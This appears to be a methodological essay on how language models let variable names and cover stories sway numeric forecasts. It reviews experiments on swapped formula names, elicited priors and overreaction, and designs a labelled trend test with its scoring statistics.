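Depth affects bending far more than width does. With C = 10⁸ and all lengths in millimetres, a beam 100 wide and 200 deep bends by 0.125 mm, while one 200 wide and 100 deep bends by 0.5 mm, four times as much.

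In every example in the prompt, the two inputs were equal, such as 100 and 100. Swapping their names leaves every example correct, so the model couldn't tell from the examples which input was the depth. It then had to predict the deflection for unequal inputs, where the answer depends on which one is the depth. One prompt named the columns as in the formula, another swapped the two names, and an anonymised one used names like "first geometric dimension" and "second geometric dimension".

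To score the answers, the researchers compared the prediction for inputs u and v with the prediction for the same values exchanged:

T = log[ŷ(u, v) / ŷ(v, u)] / log[f(u, v) / f(v, u)].

Here ŷ is the model's prediction, f is the formula with its original names, and T is the relation score. If the model predicts 0.125 mm and 0.5 mm for the two beams, its ratio matches the formula's and T is 1. If it predicts the same deflection for both, T is 0. If it swaps the two deflections, T is −1. Predictions of 0.25 mm and 0.5 mm give a T of 0.5, because a factor of two is half of a factor of four on a logarithmic scale.

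Exchanging the names reversed the predictions. The median score was positive in all 25 tasks with the original names and negative in all 25 with the names exchanged. Under the anonymised prompt, it was at or very near 0. The size of the effect varied widely between models. Exchanging the names moved Gemini 3 Flash's score by a median of 2.00, a complete reversal, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by 0.46.

This comparison is unusually clean because the named prompts contained the same digits and words, and differed only in which description went with which column. But it doesn't show a bias, because the examples fitted both versions equally well. The names were the only evidence about which input was which, so a sensible forecaster would have used them.

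### Adding examples that contradict the names

For 12 of the tasks, Ma and colleagues then replaced some of the five examples with ones that followed the exchanged formula. In the beam task, such an example might show a beam 100 wide and 200 deep bending by 0.5 mm, although the names imply 0.125 mm.

With anonymised inputs, five contradicting examples moved the pooled median score from 0 to −0.86. With the original names, the score started at 0.89 and the five examples lowered it only to −0.24, about as much effect as 2.4 examples would have had without the names. Five anonymised examples that supported the original formula moved the score to 0.86, almost exactly as far the other way, so the weaker effect with names was not due to the models finding one direction easier to learn.

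These scores give a direct estimate of the prior weight:

prior weight = (T with names − T anonymised) / (1 − T anonymised).

The denominator is the distance from the anonymised score to 1, the score of a model that ignored the examples completely. The numerator is how far the names move the score toward 1. With five contradicting examples, the pooled scores give a weight of (−0.24 + 0.86) / (1 + 0.86) = 0.33. With only one, they give 0.56. Ma and colleagues averaged the weight over one to five contradicting examples and got 0.43.

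The prior weight behind that average varied widely between formulas. It was 0.17 for a formula that combines bending and twisting in a shaft, and 1.00 for the shear strength of soil. For the soil formula, the median score stayed at 1 even when all five examples contradicted the names. With the same examples but no names, the score was −0.97. The models could therefore detect the pattern in the numbers, but the names stopped them from using it.

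In a further experiment with 20 examples, the prior weight fell towards 0 as more of the examples contradicted the names. The soil task was again an exception, because Claude Opus 4.5 followed the names no matter how many examples contradicted them.

Following the names over the examples is defensible only if the errors are in the examples and not in the row to be predicted. The soil formula is standard engineering, so a person who saw data that broke it might suspect that someone had mixed up the columns. But if the columns were mixed up throughout the table, they would be mixed up in the new row too, and the best prediction would still follow the examples.

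### The Bayesian observer

To see whether the models were updating as Bayes' rule requires, Ma and colleagues fitted a simple forecaster that considers just two possibilities, the original formula and the exchanged one. They called it a Bayesian observer. After k contradicting examples, it gives the original formula the probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − kb)),

and its expected relation score is 2P − 1. The number a measures how strongly the names favour the original formula, and is 0 when the inputs are anonymised. The number b measures how much each contradicting example counts, and is the same with or without names. So the names can change where the observer starts but not how it learns.

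In the fits for GPT-5.2, the names gave the original formula a median probability of 0.81, or odds of about 4.3 to 1, and each contradicting example divided those odds by 1.58. After three such examples, the odds are roughly even. After five, the expected score is −0.40 with names and −0.82 without, which makes the prior weight 0.23. It falls to 0.03 after ten. These medians come from different tasks, so the calculation is only an illustration and doesn't reproduce any single result.

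| Model | Prior weight (95% interval) | Probability the names give the original formula | Change in odds per contradicting example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.81 (0.73–0.91) | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 (0.64–0.85) | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) | 0.81 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.29 (0.22–0.38) | 0.72 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 (0.01–0.10) | 0.60 | 1.07 |

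The prior weights come from the prompts with five examples, and the other two columns from the observer fitted to the prompts with 20.

For four of the five models, the observer described the general pattern well. Ma and colleagues fitted it to prompts with at most five contradicting examples and used it to predict the prior weights for 8, 12, 16 and 20. The predicted and actual weights correlated at 0.87 to 0.997. With only four points per model, all on a declining curve, high correlations are not very surprising. Predictions for individual tasks were much less accurate, with typical errors of 0.26 to 0.58 on a scale from −1 to 1. A goodness-of-fit test didn't reject the observer for any model, but the observer had two adjustable numbers for every task, which makes it hard to reject.

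DeepSeek-V3.2 was the exception, with a correlation of −0.80 between predicted and actual prior weights. Its predictions moved towards the contradicting examples about twice as fast with the names as without them. The observer can't produce this speedup, because names don't affect its speed of learning. Ma and colleagues don't establish why it happened.

DeepSeek's prior weight of 0.04 is not a sign of good judgement. When only the names could tell the inputs apart, its typical prediction was 56% away from the right answer, compared with 0.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. When there were no names, it also learned the least from each contradicting example. Ma and colleagues suggest choosing a model with a small prior weight when new data may depart from established knowledge. That is reasonable, but a user would also want to check that the model can read the data.

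A good fit doesn't show that the models gave the names the right amount of weight, either. The researchers estimated b from the models' behaviour rather than calculating it from the examples. The examples came from exact formulas, and the two versions of the formula differed by at least 25% on each contradicting example. A forecaster who considered only those two versions and trusted the data would be sure of the answer after one such example, but the models behaved as though each were weak evidence.

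If a forecaster thinks that a share ε of the rows have their two inputs mixed up, each contradicting row should change the odds by a factor of (1 − ε) / ε. GPT-5.2's factor of 1.58 would be justified if ε were 0.39, which means believing that nearly two rows in five were wrong. Few people would assume that about a table without a specific reason. By the coherence standard, then, the names probably kept too much influence, even though they lost it roughly as Bayes' rule describes.

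Part of the problem seems to be how the models read numbers. Without any names, the pooled score was still 0 after one contradicting example and only −0.11 after two, when one should have been enough. As with the coin flips, undercounting the data leaves the prior with too much weight. The weakness Siddiqui and colleagues saw in GPT-4 may therefore contribute to the names' influence in newer models, though this experiment can't separate the two.

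### From formulas to trends

Among these studies, a small test by Siddiqui and colleagues comes closest to testing a cover story on a real trend. They gave GPT-4 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air up to 1980 and asked it to predict values from 1990 to 1992. When the prompt labeled the data only as X and Y, the forecasts were too low and the seasonal cycle had the wrong length. Explaining what the numbers measured improved both, and the forecasts were then about as good as those of a Gaussian process that an expert had designed for the same series.

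In this case the story raised the forecast and made it more accurate. This may be because GPT-4, when asked for its rules, described only an upward trend with a cycle from the bare numbers, but added that the rise was speeding up when it had the description. The model may also have remembered the answer, since this is one of the best-known records in climate science. The researchers hid the observatory's name, added some noise and shifted the values by one unit, which is little disguise for a quantity that rose by about 15 units between 1980 and 1990. They also tried only a true description, so the experiment can't show what GPT-4 would have done with a misleading one.

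Two of Ma and colleagues' formula tasks had elapsed time as an input. The prior weight was 0.25 when the model predicted how far an object had fallen through a resisting fluid and 0.87 when it predicted the radioactivity of a sample, though both are familiar physics. A single figure for how much models rely on a story about change over time would hide this difference.

Even in these tasks, the rows were separate cases in random order, each with its own elapsed time, so the models were not forecasting a series. A trend has a fixed order, and order alone can affect the answer. When Nafar and colleagues sorted anonymised examples by output, the models' average prediction rose with ascending order and fell with descending order. A steadily rising series is also in ascending order, so some of the upward pull in a forecast may come from the order of the numbers, and that part would remain if the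 series were labelled "Series A".

The kind of disagreement is also different. The formula tasks offered two exact rules, and the names suggested one of them. A label on a trend usually suggests a range of plausible slopes, as in the side-effects example, and the data are noisy. No single observation would show that the label is wrong, so it is easier to justify letting the label keep some influence. But a model's prior about landlines or vaccines is less certain than its prior about the physics of a beam, so the label should have less influence to begin with. It isn't obvious which of these differences matters more.

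It seems likely that names alone can change a numeric prediction in other settings too, and that they matter most when there is little data. A series that someone pastes into a chatbot often has only a handful of points. The size of the effect in other settings is much harder to predict, because it varied widely between models and between tasks for the same model.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models than those Ma and colleagues tested, and the formula tasks ran only with reasoning switched off. Reasoning largely corrected the weighting errors in Li and colleagues' coin-flip experiment, and it might also correct errors caused by names. A model that wrote down the beam formula and checked it against each row would find the first contradiction immediately, but it would still have to choose between the row and the label.

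## Building the test: the model's beliefs, the series and the stories

In the formula tasks, the researchers could look up how a beam bends, so they knew what the names implied before they ran anything. No such reference exists for a model's prior about a trend like diesel car sales, so a test on trends has to measure that prior before showing the model any data.

### Asking the model what it expects

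The simplest way to measure a model's beliefs is to ask for a forecast from the story alone. When Ma and colleagues gave models the variable names and no examples, the typical error was 66% of the true values. A label gives little idea of a series' level, but the test mainly needs the slope, so it helps to give the model one starting value. If the prompt states that a site sold 107 diesel cars in month 1 and the model predicts 96 for month 12, the implied slope is (96 − 107) / 11 = −1 a month.

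The tester can also ask the model directly which way the quantity is heading, how fast, and how sure it is. Zou and Liu (2026) did this for regression in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asking Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the likely size of each coefficient (how much the output changes with one input) and for a standard deviation. A slope is such a coefficient, with time as the only input. On three problems built from formulas that the prompt didn't show, Gemini gave the right direction for every input that mattered and exactly zero for every input that didn't, but it got the sizes wrong. A model's answer about direction therefore deserves more trust than its answer about rate.

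Repeating the question does little to help recover the true coefficient. The models' errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated draws and paraphrases, and the average of 20 draws was no more accurate than a single draw. This consistency is mildly reassuring when the goal is only to learn what the model believes, because differently worded questions seem to elicit much the same belief.

Stated uncertainty is the weakest part. The models' 95% intervals contained between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the problem. Zou and Liu also cite *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), in which the 95% intervals from 11 models contained the truth only 9–44% of the time. Larger models were more accurate in that study, but extra reasoning didn't consistently help. An interval that misses the truth can still accurately report an overconfident belief, and the coherence standard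 depends only on the belief. It would be a bigger problem if the model forecast from a different belief than the one it stated.

There is some evidence, from an older model, that the prior a model states can differ from the one it uses to predict. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) first asked GPT-3.5-turbo for its prior, using 100 versions of the prompt. They then gave it inputs without any examples, asked it to predict the outputs, and fitted a linear model to its predictions to recover the prior it had used. This differed from the stated prior on all five real datasets, by 0.15 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum difference). The priors in use were often centred near zero, so Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model had knowledge it failed to apply when predicting. To allow for this, a tester can work out the justified story effect under each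 prior and call a forecast biased only if it lies outside the range they give.

Asking a model directly is also uninformative for the neutral story. When Zou and Liu removed the names, Claude Opus 4.7 always gave every coefficient a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. When they forbade zero, its guesses had the right sign about half the time. A model asked about "series A" will probably report no expectation, even though forecasts from bare numbers do reflect one. The forecast under the neutral story therefore has to be measured on real prompts that contain data.

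If a model exposes its token probabilities, a tester can read its prior from them without sampling. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) did this in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, using prompts that contained no evidence for any answer, though they studied ciphers and social stereotypes, not trends. A tester can also ask the model which of two statements is more likely, which suits beliefs that can't be expressed as a slope.

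### Iterated in-context learning

A more elaborate method feeds the model's answers back to it. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted it from experiments on people. To find out what GPT-4 believed about men's lifespans, they ran a loop:

1. Tell the model that a man is, say, 42 years old, and ask what age he will reach.
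2. Record the answer, say 78.
3. Draw a new age at random between 1 and 78, say 31.
4. Return to step 1 with a man aged 31.

They ran 100 of these chains for 12 rounds each, starting from random ages, and treated the last answers as samples from the prior. Each round starts a new prompt without the model's earlier answers.

This can work because the prior is the one distribution that the loop leaves unchanged. Suppose the lifespans in the chains already follow the prior. If the loop draws an age for each lifespan, and the model then draws a new lifespan from its posterior for each age, the new lifespans also follow the prior. Chains that start elsewhere drift towards the prior, so the starting ages eventually stop mattering.

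Zhu and Griffiths applied the method to six everyday quantities: men's lifespans, film takings, film lengths, poem lengths, pharaohs' reigns and cake baking times. For all six, GPT-4's most common value matched that of people in earlier experiments. They compared the graphs by eye because the human data were available only as figures. The full distributions sometimes differed, most clearly for the pharaohs, whose reigns people tended to overestimate and GPT-4 did not. They estimated that the lifespan chains settled after two rounds, but the film takings chains needed 11 of the 12.

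The method assumes that the model answers with a random draw from its posterior. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that if it doesn't, the chains can appear to reveal a prior when the model has none. In a coin-flip version, GPT-4 received the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in the next 100. The chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, as they had with people, and Zhu and Griffiths took this to be the prior. But a model that simply copies the share of heads it is given would reach the same extremes. Given three heads in ten, it predicts 30 in 100, and the program then simulates ten new flips with a 30% chance of heads. Eventually all ten flips come up the same, and the chain never changes again. If every chain starts from three heads, 30% of them end at all heads and 70% at all tails.

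Cui and Yu therefore recommend varying the starting value, because a chain that reflects a real prior should end in the same place wherever it starts. On coin flips, GPT-4o-mini failed this check. Llama-3.1-70B, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, and their distributions didn't cluster at the two extremes. On lifespans, all six models they tested passed.

Passing is not enough for a trend test, because a chain can find the centre of the prior and still get its width wrong. Take the prior from the side-effects example, a slope of −1 with an SD of 1. Each round generates eight counts around the current slope, and the model's estimate becomes the next slope. Suppose the model always replies with its best estimate instead of a random draw. The chain still settles around −1 from any start, but the variance v of its slopes settles where

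v = 0.724² × (v + 1/2.625),

which gives v ≈ 0.42 and an SD of about 0.65. A tester who took that to be the prior's SD would calculate a justified prior weight of 0.48 instead of 0.28, and would accept a story effect of −14.3 where only −8.3 is justified.

The imperfect updating seen with coin flips is a problem here too. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports it for several model families answering without reasoning. Iterated chains therefore work best as a check on the centre of the prior for a few stories, alongside the methods that need less compute.

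### Series from a known process

Generated series have two advantages over real ones. The model can't have memorised them, and the tester knows the process behind them and so can calculate the best possible forecast. Four kinds of process cover most of what a story might suggest:

| Process | Formula before noise | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rising or falling line | a + bt | Changes by b at every step |
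| Exponential growth | a × e^(rt) | Rises faster and faster |
| Saturation | L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | Rises in an S-shape towards a ceiling L |
| Mean reversion | μ + φ × (previous value − μ) | Returns towards an average μ, with φ between 0 and 1 |

The exponential and saturating series are most useful as a pair, because their early stretches look the same and a forecaster can reasonably use the story to choose between them. Mean reversion produces runs that can be mistaken for trends. If μ is 100, φ is 0.8 and the last value is 120, the best forecast four steps ahead is 100 + 0.8⁴ × 20, or about 108, even if the last few points have been climbing.

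Each process should appear at several lengths and noise levels, because a justified story effect shrinks as data accumulate and grows with noise. With eight points and the prior from the side-effects example, the justified effect is −2.6 when the noise has an SD of 2, −8.3 at an SD of 4 and −18.1 at an SD of 8. A model whose story effect is the same at all three noise levels isn't adjusting for how informative the data are, whatever its prior.

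The test uses ten random series for each combination of five types (counting rising and falling lines separately), three lengths and two noise levels, which makes 300 series. Pairing each series with each of six stories gives 1,800 prompts, and sampling each prompt 20 times gives 36,000 forecasts.

### How people extend trends

Research on human forecasters suggests which stories are worth testing and how a careless design can go wrong. The most useful experiments are by Harvey and Reimers, who set out to explain why forecasters damp trends. Forecasters might start from the last data point and adjust too little for the trend, drift towards the average of the trends they have seen during the experiment, or have learned that real growth tends to slow down.

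In the first experiment, the 662 people included in the analysis saw 20 series of 50 sales figures and marked where the next eight would fall. They overshot the curves that were levelling off, which rules out a general failure to adjust far enough. Noisier series increased both this overshoot and the usual damping. People also forecast the same curve higher when the other curves in their set were steeper.

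In the second experiment, people extrapolated straight lines and were paid for accuracy. When a line rose by 0.6 pixels per step, their forecasts rose by 0.89 with little noise and 1.20 with more. When it rose by 6.2, their forecasts rose by 5.42 and 4.89 respectively. In both cases, extra noise moved the forecasts further towards a moderate slope, much as putting more weight on the prior would.

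Drift towards the average of the set could still explain these results, so in the third experiment each person saw only one series. The 965 people in the analysis still damped the straight and accelerating series. The overshoot on slowing curves was weaker, and it disappeared when the researchers kept the most extreme answers. This left expectations learned from everyday life as the explanation. Harvey and Reimers also cite a 1983 study by Keren in which Israelis damped rising food prices much less than Canadians did, apparently because the Israelis had lived through higher inflation.

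If a language model forecasts several series in one conversation, a steep one may raise its forecast for the next, so every prompt should start a new conversation. The data's format also matters. In a 2019 talk, *Judgment in forecasting*, Harvey showed results in which people damped trends more when they read the data from a table than from a graph, and a list of numbers in a prompt is closer to a table.

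### Profits and losses

The third experiment also varied whether people read that the series showed a company's profits or its losses. Forecasts for profits averaged 0.36 pixels above the trend line, and forecasts for losses averaged 2.10 pixels below it. This difference was small, since the series spanned about 300 pixels, but it was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003) and it grew for periods further ahead.

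This is about the closest human evidence to the question about language models, because the same series received two labels. However, the instructions also told the profit group that it was advising "a successful company" that was planning acquisitions, and the loss group that it was advising a company that might be put up for sale. Those details, rather than the words "profit" and "loss", may explain some of the difference between the groups.

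Harvey and Reimers offer two explanations. People may be optimistic, and so expect more of a good thing and less of a bad one. Or they may expect someone to act, as when managers try to reverse falling profits or rising losses but leave rising profits alone. To tell these explanations apart, Harvey and Reimers suggest repeating the experiment with something nobody can control, such as volcanic eruptions. If the difference remained, optimism would be the better explanation. They already leaned slightly towards optimism because they had found a similar difference in series with no trend to reverse. In the 2019 talk, Harvey called optimism the most likely explanation.

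A neutral story offers another way to separate them, which the human experiment couldn't use because every participant saw one label or the other. The two explanations predict different story effects:

| Series and label | Optimism | Expected action |
|---|---|---|
| Rising, desirable | Higher | No change |
| Rising, undesirable | Lower | Lower |
| Falling, desirable | Higher | Higher |
| Falling, undesirable | Lower | No change |

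The first and last rows are the informative ones, because a test that used only rising losses and falling profits would show an effect without showing what caused it.

It would help to know in advance whether language models are optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, appear to answer this. They gave 16 models 60 everyday scenarios and asked for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. Their score is

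P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

and they call a positive score optimistic. Fourteen models scored between +4.2 and +16.6, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −5.1 and −7.7.

But this score is the sum of the two probabilities minus 100, so it treats success and failure alike. A model that gives a student a 60% chance of passing an exam and a 60% chance of failing it scores +20, though it favours neither outcome. A model that gives 90% and 10% scores 0, even if 90% is far too high for that student. The scores do show that most of these models gave too much probability to whichever outcome the question named. The tester should therefore ask for the next value under every label, and never how likely the series is to rise. It remains unknown whether a model is optimistic about trends, so the tester has to measure this for each model.

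### Choosing the other stories

For the aligned and opposed stories, the best pairs differ by a single word and describe quantities whose opposite trends are clear from the training text. For example, electric car sales and diesel car sales are counts of the same kind of thing, at similar sizes, but most models should expect the first to rise and the second to fall. The tester still has to confirm this for each model using the measurements of its prior.

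An invented label such as "tolvic events" looks as specific as a real one but carries no facts. If the forecast with this label differs from the neutral one, the cause is something other than knowledge, such as the unfamiliar tokens or a meaning the model infers from the word. The word shouldn't resemble the name of a drug or a disease.

Where the story appears also matters. Zou and Liu kept the column names in 28 regression problems and shuffled only the one-line descriptions beneath them. In 17 of the problems, the prior the model gave was almost unchanged. When the names meant nothing, such as "X1" to "X8", the prior followed the shuffled descriptions. A tester who rewrites the description but keeps the old column names might therefore miss a real story effect.

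### Confounds

Even a well-chosen pair of stories can differ in ways unrelated to the model's beliefs about the subject, most obviously in wording. Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence of background to their scenarios, such as that a company's founder had ten years' experience or none. Switching between the favourable and unfavourable sentence changed GPT-5.4's answers by 20.5 percentage points and Claude Sonnet's by 25.8. The models were right to react, because those sentences contained relevant information, but a story that implies a "successful company" would shift the answers in the same way without anyone noticing.

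A general expectation that things rise is harder to detect. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent about 10,000 tasks with one input and one output, such as predicting weight from calories. About 75% of the relationships were straight lines, and the slopes were heavily skewed towards positive values. A small network trained on these tasks learned rising lines better than falling ones, as people do. The language model was inventing data rather than forecasting, so this doesn't prove that it would forecast too high. But if it did, a test with only rising series would make every aligned story look more persuasive than it was.

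| Confound | How it can mimic a story effect | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible magnitudes | 107 diesel cars a month is sensible for one dealer and absurd for a country | Choose values that suit every story |
| Units | "Percent" implies a ceiling, and "dollars" brings in inflation | Use plain counts throughout |
| Dates | "March 2020" brings real events to mind | Write "month 1", "month 2" |
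| Number formatting | A currency sign or a step from 99 to 100 changes the tokens | Keep the digits identical, and keep all values and likely forecasts at three digits |
| Prompt length | Extra words can change the forecast whatever they say | Match the stories in tokens |
| Wording | Other phrases add information of their own | Change only the label, and repeat the test with several templates |
| Expectation that things rise | All forecasts shift upwards | Subtract the neutral forecast, and include a falling copy of each series |

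The control for magnitudes matters because models change how much they use the names when the names don't match the values, as the experiment with rescaled columns showed. No single template can fully control for wording. If the story effect changes sign when the tester rephrases the question, the first result was due to the phrasing.

### A complete set of prompts

The following series has the same mean, fitted slope and noise as the side-effects example. Every prompt uses the same template:

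> The numbers below are monthly counts of [story] at one site, from month 1 to month 8.
>
> 107, 101, 108, 117, 111, 120, 116, 128
>
> What will the count be in month 12? Reply with one whole number.

| Type of story | Words that replace [story] |
|---|---|
| Neutral | type A events |
| Invented word | new tolvic events |
| Aligned | electric car sales |
| Opposed | diesel car sales |
| Desirable | new customer compliments |
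| Undesirable | new customer complaints |

The phrase "at one site" makes counts of this size plausible for all six stories. Each story has three words, but tokenisers differ, so the tester should count the tokens for each model. Testing optimism about something that nobody controls would need a second pair, such as clear and cloudy nights at an observatory, because a company can act on complaints. The observatory counts would have to be yearly, because a month has fewer than 107 nights.

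Changing the final question adapts the test to its other uses. Replacing it with "Continue the straight-line trend in these numbers to month 12" applies the instruction standard. Removing the question and ending the prompt after "128," makes the model continue a list instead of answering a request.

To measure the prior, the tester removes the series and supplies only the first value:

> The monthly count of [story] at one site was 107 in month 1. What will the count be in month 12? Reply with one whole number.

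For the falling copy, the tester subtracts each value from 250:

> 143, 149, 142, 133, 139, 130, 134, 122

The fitted line now falls by 3 a month and reaches 114 in month 12, compared with 136 for the original, so the forecasts should still have three digits. The two car stories also swap roles, with diesel sales now aligned and electric sales opposed. If a model forecasts higher for "electric" than for "type A" on both series, it could be using a belief about electric cars or reacting to the word. The measured prior helps to tell these apart, because a belief should shift both forecasts towards the same expected slope, and shift the forecast more for the series whose slope is further from it.

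## Scoring the forecasts and separating the story from general extrapolation errors

A tester can start scoring the 36,000 forecasts from these prompts by calculating the story effect. Suppose a model forecasts 136 for month 12 when the rising series counts "type A events" and 124 when it counts "diesel car sales". (The forecasts in these worked examples are invented.) The story effect is 124 − 136 = −12.

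That number is hard to judge alone. Dividing the shift by the one we would see if the model ignored the data gives the prior weight:

prior weight = (neutral forecast − story forecast) / (neutral forecast − forecast from the prior alone).

This measure has the same form as the one for named variables. If the model's prior slope for diesel sales is −1 a month, the forecast from the prior alone is 106, and the weight on the prior is (136 − 124) / (136 − 106) = 12/30 = 0.40. The justified weight for this series is 0.276 if the prior slope has an SD of 1, so the model's weight is nearly one and a half times the justified one.

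To get the 106, the tester should take only the slope from the answer the model gives when it sees just the 107 from month 1. With a slope of −1, the model answers 96 for month 12. A line with that slope through the centre of all eight counts gives 113.5 − 7.5 = 106. Putting 96 in the formula instead would give a weight of 12/40 = 0.30 and remove most of the excess, but only because 96 ignores the level of the other seven counts.

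### When the ratio breaks down

The formula fails when the story and the data imply nearly the same forecast. Suppose the label is "electric car sales" and the prior alone gives 134. The denominator is then 2, so a random change of two points in the story forecast produces a prior weight of 1 or −1. For an aligned story, the tester should report the story effect in the units of the series, with an interval, and leave out the weight.

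Averaging the weights of many series has the same problem, because a few tiny denominators can swamp the rest. It is safer to calculate one pooled weight. If the gap is the denominator for each series and the shift is the numerator,

pooled weight = sum of (shift × gap) / sum of gap².

For example, three series with gaps of 30, 20 and 2 and shifts of 12, 8 and −3 have separate weights of 0.40, 0.40 and −1.50, which average −0.23. The pooled weight is 514/1304 = 0.39, because the series with the gap of 2 has little effect on it.

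The estimated weight can still be biased because the neutral forecast appears in both the shift and the gap. A chance error in that forecast moves both in the same direction, so a model that ignores the story can appear to have a positive weight. Using half of the neutral samples for the shift and the other half for the gap removes most of this bias.

Weights below 0 or above 1 should stay in the results. A weight above 1 means the forecast went past the prior, and a negative weight means it moved away from the prior. Both can happen by chance, and changing only the negative weights to 0 would make the average too high.

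### Pairing, samples and spread

Because every series appears under every story, the tester can subtract the forecast under one story from the forecast under another for the same series. This reduces variation unrelated to the story, which arises because some series end much higher than others. Suppose the forecasts under each story have an SD of 20 across series, and the two forecasts for the same series correlate at 0.92. The differences between them then have an SD of 20 × √(2 × (1 − 0.92)) = 8.

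The direction of each shift also matters. A prior belief that diesel sales fall by 1 a month justifies an effect of −8.3 on the series that rises by 3 a month, but +4.1 on the falling copy, which falls faster than the prior predicts. The plain average, −2.1, understates the story's effect on both series because the opposite signs partly cancel. Counting every shift towards the prior as positive gives an average of 6.2.

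With 20 samples per prompt, the median is a sensible summary because one garbled reply, such as 1360 for 136, hardly affects it. But it can hide a split between two groups of answers. If 11 samples under the diesel label are 136 and the other nine are 110, the median is 136 but the mean is 124.3. If two more samples switched to 110, the median would drop to 110. Also reporting the mean and the share of samples below the last observed value would reveal the split.

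The tester can also compare the spread of the samples with what Bayes' rule implies. In the diesel example, the forecast should have an SD of 6.3 without the prior and 5.8 with it, so the label should narrow the spread slightly. If the label widens the spread instead, the model may be treating the conflict as a choice between two explanations, that either the label is misleading or the recent rise is.

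### How many series the test needs

The number of series depends on the SD of the paired differences and the smallest shift worth detecting. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size if it exists),

number of series = ((1.96 + 0.84) × SD / shift)².

With an SD of 8 and a shift of 2, the tester needs 11.2² = 125.4, or 126 series. With different series under each story and an SD of 20, the tester would need about 1,570 per story. Drawing more samples per prompt reduces sampling randomness, but it helps less than adding series because a story may affect some series more than others, and only more series can average that out.

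By the same formula, the test can detect an average shift of about 1.3 with all 300 series, and about 2.2 with the 100 series at each length. One hundred series are plenty at eight points, where the justified effect in the side-effects example was −8.3. At 24 points the justified effect was −0.9, and detecting it would take about 620 series. If the tester detects no shift at 24 points, the label may have no effect on the model's forecasts, or it may have exactly the justified effect. The result would still rule out an effect that stayed at −8 as the series got longer.

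The tester can estimate a 95% interval for the average effect by resampling whole series. A program draws 300 series at random from the original 300, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the forecasts for each series together, recalculates the average, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval covers the middle 95% of those averages. Resampling individual forecasts would treat 20 answers to one prompt as 20 independent pieces of evidence, which would make the interval too narrow.

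Comparing five stories with the neutral one also gives five chances of a false alarm. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Holm's method corrects for this by testing the smallest p-value against 0.05/5, the next against 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Reaching 80% power at the strictest threshold takes 187 series instead of the 126 needed at 0.05. A tester who names one main comparison in advance, such as diesel sales against type A events, can test it at the full 5% level.

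### Errors that occur under any label

Models can misjudge a trend whatever its label, and without a neutral forecast a tester can easily mistake such errors for a story effect or overlook a real one. The rising series ends at 128, while the fitted line ends at 124. Suppose a model forecasts 140 under the neutral story, by starting from the last value and adding 3 a month, and 128 under the diesel label. Without the neutral forecast, a tester would compare 128 with the fitted line's 136 and find a shift of −8, almost exactly what the prior justifies. The real story effect is −12, but an unrelated error of +4 offset part of it.

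A forecast that starts from an unusually high last value is an example of overreaction, which means responding more to recent values than the underlying process warrants. *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) measured overreaction in people with a task that researchers have since given to language models. The task uses first-order autoregressive, or AR(1), series, which have the same form as the mean-reverting series in the test, except that the persistence is written ρ instead of φ. Each value is the long-run average, plus ρ times the previous value's deviation from that average, plus a random shock. When ρ is 0, the latest value carries no information about the next one, so the best forecast is always the average. When ρ is 1, the best forecast is the latest value.

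*Overreaction and Working Memory* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, describes the main experiment. The researchers recruited 207 people online and showed each of them 40 values of a series with an average of 0, shocks with an SD of 20, and a persistence between 0 and 1. The instructions described the series only as a "stable random process". In each of the next 40 rounds, people forecast the next two values and saw one new value. They earned more for accurate forecasts.

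Afrouzi and colleagues measured overreaction by fitting a straight line that predicts people's forecasts from the latest value. The line's slope is the implied persistence, the value of ρ for which those forecasts would have been right. It was 0.85 when the true value was 0.6, and 0.45 when the true value was 0. If the latest value was 20 points higher, people raised their next forecast by about 17 points instead of 12 when ρ was 0.6, and by about 9 points instead of 0 when ρ was 0. When ρ was 1, they were about right.

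People also overreacted more when forecasting further ahead, which matters here because the test asks for a value four months past the data. Afrouzi and colleagues think people judge the long-run average partly from the latest value, because using older values takes effort. In support of this, people overreacted less when the screen showed a red line at zero or when they had to click on the value from ten rounds earlier.

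In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave the task to six language models, using charts of 100 simulated series for each of six levels of persistence. When forecasting one step ahead, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true persistence. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the researchers class as smaller models, overreacted, and like people they overreacted most when persistence was low. Five steps ahead, the three larger models overreacted too. A model that forecasts the next value well therefore may not do well four months out.

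In one version of the task, the researchers told the three larger models that the series was a stationary AR(1) process, gave the formula, and said only that ρ was between 0 and 1. With this description, the models' one-step forecasts, which had been nearly right, showed overreaction. Afrouzi and colleagues had given the same description to computer science and engineering students at MIT, and it made no detectable difference to their forecasts.

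Bini and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded the models. The description may also have worked as a cover story. Many economic series are highly persistent, so the term "AR(1)" may lead a model to put too much weight on a high ρ. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a technical description can affect the forecasts even if it names no subject. "Type A events" is a safer baseline, and testers can add "AR(1) process" as another story.

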